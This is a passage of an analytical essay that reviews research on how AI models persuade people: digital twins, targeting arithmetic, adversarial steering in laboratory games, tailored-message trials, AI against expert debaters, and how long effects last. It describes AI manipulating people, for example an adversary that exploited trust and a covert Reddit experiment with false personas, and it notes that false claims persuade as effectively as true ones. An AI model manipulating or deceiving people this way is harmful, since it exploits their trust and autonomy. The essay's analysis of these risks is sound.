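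The simulations picked the same answer as the real person 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the widely quoted result that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. The baselines make this less striking. Random guessing would get 27% right, and a simulation that knew only a person's age, gender, race and politics got roughly 58% right, or 71% on the relative measure. Adding two hours of a person's life story therefore raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

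A much shorter transcript may be enough for most of that gain. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the relative score fell only from 85% to 79%. Many people tell a companion chatbot as much in an evening as the remaining 20% contained.

The interviews helped less in predicting decisions about money. Participants also played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with or entrust to another player. The interview-based simulations predicted these amounts no better than simulations based on demographics did. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, an article about the project, says such systems are still some way from being reliable.

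Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed data about a real person to answer on that person's behalf. The researchers gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, which covered personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics and had taken about two and a half hours to collect. They then compared each twin with its human across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job.

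They measured accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 83% accurate. Correlation measures whether people who score high on a question also have twins who score high on it.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
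| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 62.9% | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75% is only two percentage points higher than the 73% that a model gets with no information about the person. Assuming a bell curve, as above, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins would correctly pick which of two people scores higher about 56% of the time.

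The two projects disagree less than they seem to, because they calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues calculated them across the questions that one person answered, so a model can score higher by predicting which things nearly everyone rates above others. Peng and colleagues calculated them across people who answered the same question. A persuader deciding whom to contact needs to know how people differ, so Peng and colleagues' lower figures are the relevant ones. Peng and colleagues also used new questions, which could not have been in the models' training data.

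The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. They also behaved too rationally. In a new experiment they failed to show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is preselected, but they did show it in a classic version that was probably in their training data. This is a serious flaw for anyone rehearsing a manipulation on a twin, because the real person has weaknesses that the twin lacks.

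Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so better models could improve on them. However, the choice of model made little difference in the tests. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they found under any setting was 0.23.

### What a message will change

The individual effect of a message on person i is the outcome with the message minus the outcome without it:

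$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

For the nurse, on a scale from 0 to 100, Y(1) could be her willingness to take the shifts after reading the appeal, and Y(0) her willingness at the same moment if she had not read it. As with the blood-pressure reminder, only one of the two happens, and neither her earlier answer nor a similar nurse's answer is a reliable substitute for the one that doesn't.

A randomized experiment gets round this for the average effect, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages. It does not work for the spread of the effects. If σ is the standard deviation of the individual effects, then

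$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}\,Y(1) + \mathrm{Var}\,Y(0) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y(1),Y(0)\big)$$

Researchers can estimate the first two terms from the two groups in an experiment. The last term depends on how people's two possible answers are correlated, but researchers see only one answer from each person. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 25 points, σ could be anywhere from 0, where everyone moves by the same amount, to 50, and the two groups' answers would look the same whatever its value. Background information about the participants can narrow this range but usually can't determine σ exactly.

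A researcher can show a digital twin the message and question it, then reset it and ask again without the message. The difference between its two answers is useful only if the real person would respond in the same way, and nobody can check that for one individual.

AI simulations have a mixed record of predicting average effects. Park and colleagues ran the same five experiments on their participants and on the simulations. The simulations found an effect in the four experiments where people showed one and none in the fifth. Effect sizes in the simulations correlated at 0.98 with the human results. However, one human effect was more than ten times as large as any other, and a single extreme case almost guarantees a high correlation. Among the other four experiments, the correlation is about 0.75. The simulations also exaggerated effects, in one experiment by a factor of nine (2.97 standard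 deviations, compared with 0.33 in people). Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on questions whose wording varied between participants, a setup closer to a persuader's task of choosing between two messages.

Researchers can test a forecast of how much a message will affect each person by comparing groups. They rank people by the forecast, randomly send the message to half of those at the top and half of those at the bottom, and check whether the average effect is larger at the top. To detect an extra 1.6 points among the 1% with the highest forecasts, when answers vary by 25 points, a simple trial would need about 3,800 people who get the message and 3,800 who don't. Researchers would have to screen about 760,000 people to find that many. Adjusting for people's earlier answers could make these numbers several times smaller, but the trial would still be very large for this field.

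### What a forecast is worth

Even a weak forecast has some value, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose that two messages have the same average effect, μ. The effect of each message varies between people along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and how a person responds to one message is unrelated to how they respond to the other. A system forecasts each effect, and its forecasts have a correlation of ρ with the true effects. If a forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast, the expected true effect is

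$$E[\tau \mid z] = \mu + \rho\sigma z$$

If forecasts correlate with actual responses at ρ = 0.2, a person whose forecast is 2 standard deviations above average is expected to respond only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

The system can use its forecasts to choose words, by sending each person the message with the higher forecast. The larger of two independent draws from a standard bell curve is on average 1/√π, or about 0.56. The gain over sending everyone the same message is therefore

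$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\rho\sigma \approx 0.56\,\rho\sigma$$

Alternatively, it can use the forecasts to choose people, by taking one message and contacting only the 1% with the highest forecasts. These are the people more than 2.33 standard deviations above average, and their mean forecast is the height of the bell curve at that point divided by 0.01. The gain over contacting people at random is

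$$\frac{\varphi(2.33)}{0.01}\,\rho\sigma \approx 2.67\,\rho\sigma$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table gives both gains, in points on a 0 to 100 scale, for several assumed values.

| Spread of effects σ | Forecast correlation ρ | Gain from choosing words | Gain from choosing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
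| 10 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 13.3 |

In the first row, a message with an average effect of 5 points would move people by 5.3 points if the system chose the wording for each person, and by 6.6 points if it chose who received the message. Nobody has measured either of the assumed values well. The 0.2 used for ρ is the digital twins' correlation for predicting people's answers to questions. Predictions of how a message changes an answer could easily be worse.

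Choosing whom to contact gains more per contact than choosing what to say, because the system has far more people than messages to choose from. To gain as much from choosing messages, it would need about 160 whose effects on a person were all unrelated. The effects of real messages are probably related, since someone who gives in easily to one argument will often give in to another. If the effects of two messages have a correlation of 0.75, the gain from choosing between them is half what it would be if their effects were unrelated, while the gain from choosing people stays the same.

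This advantage depends on how many people the persuader wants to reach. In a population of 10,000, sending everyone the better of two messages adds 3,400 points in total under the assumptions in the first row. Picking the best 100 people adds only 160 points compared with picking 100 at random. A political campaign should therefore focus more on its message, while someone who can hold only 100 conversations should focus more on choosing the right people. Trials of tailored messages measure the gain from the message, so a very small effect in those trials would not rule out a gain from choosing whom to target.

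The bell curve also assumes that extreme responses are very rare. If a population includes a few highly susceptible people, finding them would be worth more than the table suggests. The model leaves out h, the harm per person in the earlier formula. A job title is often enough to show that one person's decision involves far more money than another's, so the most valuable part of targeting may not require a psychological forecast.

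### Steering choices in laboratory games

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network directly on how people's choices respond to what happens to them, rather than on personality. The network learned from records of people playing a simple game until it could predict their next choice from their earlier ones. The researchers then had a second system, the adversary, practise on this artificial player many thousands of times to learn how to push it towards a chosen goal. Finally, the adversary played against new human volunteers.

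In the first game, players chose between two squares over 100 rounds and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make players prefer one target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it learned to place rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so that the player would not see them. The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time.

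The second game tested self-control. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols. Volunteers averaged 11.7 errors when it chose the order and 9.5 when the order was random. In this game the adversary had no information about the individual player. It had learned when people in general tend to make mistakes, so the result is evidence that AI can exploit a common weakness, not that it can predict individuals.

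In the third game, volunteers acted as investors for ten rounds. Each round, they received 20 units of play money, worth a cent each, and could give any part to the adversary. The amount they gave was tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary to earn as much as it could, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalize the final earnings, narrowed the gap between the two players, so the same method can also serve a fair goal.

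The experiments show that a system can steer people by predicting their responses, without talking to them or having a description of their character. Steering works less well when the system has learned from the wrong model of the player. An adversary trained against the researchers' artificial human player got it to make the target choice 76% of the time, while an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the same player to do so only 58% of the time.

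A persuader outside the laboratory has much less control and data. The adversary in the first game controlled every reward the player received, but a chatbot has no such control over what happens to a finance officer after a decision. The training data came from hundreds of people playing the same game, whereas few decisions about large sums are as repetitive or as well recorded. The players could lose only cents, so they had little reason to look for a pattern or stop playing. The researchers measured choices only during the game, so the results don't show whether the players' preferences lasted after it ended. They also don't show whether a player who could have asked a colleague for advice would have kept investing.

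## Whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive

Only a small number of trials have studied tailored messages, and those that test tailoring fairly mostly find that it adds little. An appeal to Lachman's nurse to take the extra shifts, for example, could be the same text that every nurse at the hospital gets, or it could draw on what she has told the chatbot about her divorce and her sleep. A fair test would send each version to a large random group, keep the writer and the request the same, and compare how much each version persuades. Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review of AI persuasion that had tailored its messages to the recipients. The most quoted result in favour of tailoring compares a tailored AI with an untailored human, so it can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of using an AI.

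### Evidence that tailoring works

Much of the public fear of tailored persuasion goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The company worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and claimed that it could tailor political advertising to each voter's personality. That claim was a sales pitch, and the company never published a trial to support it. The UK's data protection regulator reviewed the company's records and concluded in 2020 that its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models. The regulator also found signs that the company's own staff had doubts.

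Academic research gave the idea more support. In 2017, the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues published results from three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers used Facebook likes to match ads to personality traits such as extraversion. Matched ads got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. These gains are relative, and very few people who see an ad buy anything. If one viewer in 10,000 would otherwise buy the product, a 50% increase means one extra buyer for every 20,000 viewers. Facebook's software also helped decide who saw each ad, so matched ads may have done better partly because they reached people who were already more interested in the product.

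Matz and another team later tested messages written by ChatGPT. Across four studies, messages fitted to people's psychological profiles outperformed untailored ones, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). Much of this evidence comes from people rating how persuasive a message seemed. Meguellati and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 400 people judged ads fitted to particular personality traits. Preferences split almost evenly between ads by AI (51.1%) and ads by human experts (48.9%). AI can apparently tailor an ad about as well as a specialist, but the experiment doesn't show whether tailoring helps, because both sets of ads were tailored.

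The most quoted result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people held short debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation (Gizmodo, *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*). When GPT-4 had this information, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

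Many accounts report the same result as an 81.2% increase in the odds, because odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are about 1.81 to 1, or 81% higher than even odds. This does not mean that GPT-4 changed 81% more minds. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that, converted from odds, runs from about 56% to 72% of the untied comparisons.

More importantly, the humans in this comparison had no personal information about their opponents, so the 64.4% combines GPT-4's advantage over a human with the advantage of having the data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but doesn't mention that this persuader was human.

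Measuring the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of large language models* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, found that GPT-4 without the data still did better than humans, but by a smaller margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, takes this to suggest that personalization was crucial. The pattern does favour tailoring, but a margin that misses statistical significance may still reflect a real effect, and finding out whether the two versions of GPT-4 differ from each other requires a separate test.

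It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the facts. Salvi told PsyPost, in *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, that the team found no linguistic "fingerprints" of personalization in its arguments. If the data helped, it presumably changed which arguments GPT-4 chose, since its style stayed the same.

### Large trials with little or no effect

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored and generic messages with 8,587 people. Participants gave demographic and political information about themselves, which GPT-4 used to write each of them a message on the spot about one of four political issues. Tailored messages moved people by 4.83 points and generic ones by 6.20.

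A gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.226), so the trial does not show that tailoring backfires. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of tailoring, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points, which limits how much tailoring could have helped. Varying the number and type of facts that GPT-4 received didn't change the conclusion.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two American experiments, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). GPT-4 always argued against the participant's position. Most versions of its argument moved people by about 2.5 to 4 points, and a message written for the individual did no better than a generic one. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 points.

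Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize each text's core argument in one sentence. The summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped, even though the full texts differed. The researchers wanted this overlap because it meant that any difference in effect would come from the tailoring and not from better arguments. But if knowing the nurse is useful because it helps find an argument that would work on her and on few others, a trial in which everyone gets much the same arguments will miss that effect. Still, GPT-4 had instructions to make the strongest case for each participant, so either it couldn't tell which arguments would suit whom, or the same few were best for nearly everyone.

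The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to an AI, mostly about political issues on which it was trying to persuade them. The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways:

- They told the model how strongly the participant agreed with the statement at the start, and gave it the participant's written explanation of that view.
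- They trained models on earlier conversations together with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each person.
- They trained a second model on the same personal data to predict which of several draft replies would persuade the participant most, and sent that reply.

Overall, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it, which made the AI about 5% more persuasive in this setting. No single method added more than one point in any of the experiments. An instruction to argue with facts and evidence added five times as much as tailoring did. The gain from tailoring is close to the 0.34 points that the invented forecaster with a correlation of 0.2 gained by choosing between two messages, though this may be a coincidence.

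### Donations, advertisements and Reddit

People can change their opinions about policy without giving anything up, so Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested whether tailoring affects what people do with money. Each participant read six social media posts that appealed for donations to cancer charities, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to someone quite different. For example, a young, left-wing, secular woman might read an appeal meant for an older, religious, right-wing man.

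In the first experiment (658 people), tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second (642 people), tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. Correct tailoring raised about a quarter of a cent more per post.

Tailoring helped only in the second experiment, and better work by the AI can't explain why, because both experiments used the same AI-written posts. The human-written posts in the second experiment were new. Their writers were ordinary Americans who wrote the tailored appeals for people like themselves and competed for a prize, and they may have known better what would persuade their readers. The trial can't confirm this, because the benefit of tailoring did not differ reliably between human and AI posts. Readers of the AI's posts rated the tailored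 and generic versions about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7) and the wrongly tailored versions less persuasive (4.55).

A wrong guess about the reader may thus be worse than no guess. This is a practical problem for anyone who relies on a model's profile of a person. *The Personalization Mirage* found that models often attribute traits to users without any basis.

Advertising on a live platform is a harder test, since nobody pays the audience to read. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written ads for a general-interest travel article on Meta's platforms. They tailored the ads to men, women, young adults and older adults by adjusting the tone, adding themes that might appeal to the group or stressing different parts of the article. None of these strategies reliably produced more likes, comments, shares or saves than a generic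 ad. Adjusting the tone for older adults lowered the share of viewers who engaged with the ad from 19% to 14%.

The researchers in the trial tailored messages only to gender or age, and they measured likes, which don't show whether people changed their minds. Meta's testing tool also doesn't randomize properly, because its software keeps selecting the users within each group who seem most likely to respond.

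El Fraihi and colleagues studied that software directly by running ads without specifying an audience and recording who saw them. An ad with no text went to an audience that was 63% male. With text in a tone meant for women, the audience was 54% male. Text in a tone meant for older people instead reduced the share of viewers aged 55 and over from 14% to 8%. Because the wording of an ad can affect who sees it on such a platform, a higher click rate, including the rates in the 2017 Facebook campaigns, is weak evidence that the wording persuaded anyone.

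The covert experiment on Reddit that Linch cites also compared tailored and generic messages. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, Reddit's forum for challenging people's opinions. To tailor some comments, they used a second model to guess the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from the user's past posts. The users had not consented to the experiment, and the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. When the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

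According to a draft the team had already shared, users credited about 18% of the tailored comments with changing their view, compared with 17% of the generic AI comments and 3% of comments by people. The work has not been peer reviewed, and nobody outside the team can easily check it. If these figures are accurate, both kinds of AI comments changed views far more often than comments by people did, but tailoring made almost no difference.

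In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had a model reply to toxic comments on Reddit, sometimes giving it ten of the user's earlier posts or a summary of twenty. Paid raters, who had consented to take part, found a few simple versions that combined the user's history with the surrounding conversation more persuasive than generic replies. Several other ways of using context made the replies worse. The raters hadn't written the toxic comments, so the study can't show how the people who did would have reacted. Cima and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which AI replies tailored to a hateful post could increase toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posting.

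### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. In the first donation experiment, tailored posts seemed to work better than wrongly tailored ones but no better than generic ones. A campaign that compares matched ads with mismatched ones, such as introverted ads shown to extraverts, can therefore report a large benefit from matching even if one decent ad for everybody would have done just as well. Comparing an AI that tailors its messages with a human who doesn't also includes the effect of everything else the AI does better. Caffier and colleagues note that a study on charitable giving compared a tailored conversation with one on an unrelated topic. Experiments like this measure the effect of the whole conversation, not just the tailoring.

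A chatbot can also adapt to someone during a conversation without having a profile of them. In the *Science* trial, the AI without personal data still read everything the participant wrote and could answer their particular objections. If the nurse mentions in her second message that she can't sleep, the chatbot can use that without a file on her. The trial therefore measured what a profile adds to an AI that is already adapting. But this can't fully explain the result, because participants in Hackenburg and Margetts's trial read a single message, so the AI had no chance to adapt, and tailoring didn't help there either.

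People seem to be unreliable judges of what persuades them, so studies that rely on ratings can err in favour of either tailored or generic messages. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) looked at 73 people who changed their opinion after a conversation with an AI. They rated replies that used their own stories as the most persuasive, but the strategy most often associated with a change of stance was asking people to consider real organizations or sources. El Fraihi and colleagues surveyed 800 people about ads the researchers had tested live. Men, women and young adults all preferred the generic version, although it had done no better than the others on the platform.

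The number of messages also matters. In most of these trials, a model writes one message for each person, guessing what will persuade them. Argyle and colleagues describe an alternative, used by Tappin and colleagues, in which researchers test many messages first, learn which ones work on which demographic groups, and then choose among them. This replaces the model's guess with data, but it requires many earlier recipients facing the same decision, which a political campaign has and someone trying to influence one finance officer usually does not.

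The other way tailoring could improve is through repetition. Argyle and colleagues' participants had one encounter, lasting from seconds to a few minutes, and the researchers say the effect of repeated and longer exposure is unknown. In terms of the clinic's blood-pressure reminders, most trials have tested a single reminder, not a series of twenty in which the system also learns from one man's reactions. A companion chatbot could do this, and learning over repeated exchanges is where tailoring has the most room to improve.

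### Whether a deeper profile would help

Someone who holds the targeting view can reply that these trials tested only shallow profiles. Knowing that a woman is 42, left-wing and has a degree is little help in predicting what would make her give in, and a chatbot that has talked with her for a year has far more information. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain piece of background information might have more effect. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) criticizes earlier attempts to predict who will find an argument persuasive for relying largely on fixed attributes such as ideology and demographics. It instead infers a profile from people's past writing, on the view that their values are crucial.

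The reply is a fair objection to the trials that used only age, gender and politics. It is a weaker objection to the *Science* trial, where the AI also had the participant's explanation of their view on the issue under discussion. That explanation is probably more useful for changing someone's mind about a policy than their age or even their personality. The Reddit experiment used posting histories but reduced them to a few demographic guesses, so it provides little evidence about what an AI could do with a detailed history.

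More data about a person doesn't necessarily make forecasts much better. In Peng and colleagues' work on digital twins, using hundreds of a person's answers raised the correlation by only a third compared with using demographics alone. If the benefit of tailoring grew in proportion, it would rise from 0.43 points to about 0.57.

Signals that people don't know they are sending might be more informative. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual reality headset and talk to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the model received readings of their heart rate and pupil size. Participants learned this only after their first two conversations. When the model had the readings, people moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a 7-point scale. This is equivalent to nearly 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale,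 more than twenty times the gain in the *Science* trial, but the confidence interval runs from 1 to 18 points.

The design can't show that the readings were responsible. The model that received them was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, while the other version had neither the readings nor the instructions. In a preliminary check, judges noticed emotional adaptation in nearly every reply when the model had both, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone, so the readings did affect what it wrote. But they may have prompted it to sound emotionally attentive without giving it accurate information about the person. The model with the readings also asked fewer questions, which could have made it more forceful. Giving the model the same instructions with someone else's heartbeat readings would separate these explanations.

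A better argument for deep profiles is that most of the trials, including those with the clearest null results, tested messages about public policy. The main facts about immigration or taxes are the same for everyone, so a good generic message can already contain the best arguments. Tailoring can add more to a message about a private decision. Whether the nurse should take the shifts depends on her debts, her health and her custody hearing, and a message to all staff can't mention any of these.

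The averages are also consistent with a few large effects. If one person in 200 moved by 86 points and the rest did not move, the average gain would be 0.43, although nothing in the *Science* trial suggests that this happened. A profile that reveals a rare weakness in one person would matter a great deal for small-scale harm but would barely change the average in a trial of thousands.

However, this reply could be made about any trial, because someone can always say that more data would have worked. A trial could settle the matter by giving the same AI a participant's long private history, a stranger's history or no history, and measuring how far it sways a decision with real personal stakes. Participants would have to agree to hand over their private histories, though, and people who know that a persuader has read their messages may be more on their guard than the nurse is.

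## How far AI conversation moves people, and for how long

An AI can change people's opinions in conversation even when it knows nothing about them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* trial, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a 200-word message from the same model, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points.

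Until recently, there was little evidence that AI was more persuasive than people. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, all available by May 2025. The difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But more than half of the comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation, and several used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT.

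### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues later compared newer models with much stronger human persuaders, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, each persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions, typically for about 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI moved people about 13 points more than small talk did, and every group of human persuaders moved them less than the AI.

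| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. In the first two experiments, the best individual human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

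In the first of two attempts to close the gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. The AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. It normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

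An AI that has to pass as human could therefore lose its advantage in a small-scale attack. Someone who uses an AI to pose as a busy colleague can't answer every message instantly with 300 words. But a slowed-down AI still argues about as well as a coached champion debater, whom few people could afford to hire.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with small talk, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more.

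### Voters and campaign advertisements

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with AI shifted candidate preferences and voting intentions by more than studies of political advertising typically find. The conversations ran for three to five rounds and covered the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. These results offer a comparison with existing campaign methods that text debates between AI and people can't provide.

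Comparisons between separate studies are unreliable because the participants and questions differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with a real campaign advertisement in the same experiment. In the first of its two experiments, which had 19,145 participants in total, an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with AI raised it by 20.3 points on average across four models.

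The AI models also did better on the minimum wage, moving people 13.6 points compared with about 5.9 for the advertisement, but the advertisement's figure comes from an earlier study because a technical error left the video blank in this one. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, although even Grok beat the advertisements. The comparison doesn't control for time, and a seven-turn conversation takes much more of a person's attention than a short video.

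*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on 10,417 people and found them only about as persuasive as campaign video advertisements. Whether the chatbot said it was a human or an AI made no difference.

Newer models aren't always more persuasive, though. In the *Science* trial, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses, some from the same people. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power makes it 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.5 points apart.

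The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so someone can run a capable persuasion system without a large company's permission or a widely used product.

### Why quantity of information matters

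When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, they also cut the factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. They think this is why it lost its lead. On their account, AI persuades through claim density, the number of checkable factual claims it fits into a conversation.

Three findings support them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI. Participants who talked to the slowed-down AI gave much lower ratings to its arguments and to how much they had learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell about half as much.

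In the *Science* trial, AI also moved people more when told to argue with facts and evidence (10.6 points) than when simply told to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points on average.

It isn't clear why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. An AI that makes 37 claims may also be more likely to hit on one that a particular person is receptive to. That would help explain why tailoring adds so little, because a persuader who can try dozens of arguments in ten minutes has less need to predict which one will work.

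Accuracy mattered little to persuasion. In the expert experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (correlation of 0.05). In the *Science* trial, telling one model to use fabricated information made its claims slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

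So false claims made the AI neither more nor less persuasive. A persuader with a weak case can therefore use any claim, true or false, at least on policy questions that listeners can't easily check. Pushing models to persuade also seems to make their claims less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* trial and the study of voters, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". An adviser who leaves out a fund's exit fee misleads in this way.

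Chen, Kalla and Le found evidence against the idea that packing in more claims makes a chatbot more persuasive. In their study, the same instruction to argue with facts produced no overall gain. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for the strategies the chatbots used. Citing sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved. Urging people to take action was most strongly associated with persuasion, but a chatbot may do that more often when someone already seems to agree.

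The results may conflict because the conversations differed in length. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, the chatbot typically wrote 600 to 750 words in total. In the expert experiments, it wrote nearly 300 words in each of about six replies, or around 1,800 words, which leaves room for many more claims. The slowed-down AI is the best evidence that volume matters, because the researchers randomly assigned people to it. But it was also briefer and less informative, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims themselves.

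### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their experiments again, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments answered the same questions as before, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

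The participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the participants gave away. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they hadn't published their plan for it in advance. But the AI's remaining lead on policy was still there when they adjusted for people who didn't reply.

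Other studies checked sooner and found that more of the effect remained.

| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science* trial | 1 month | 36–42% |
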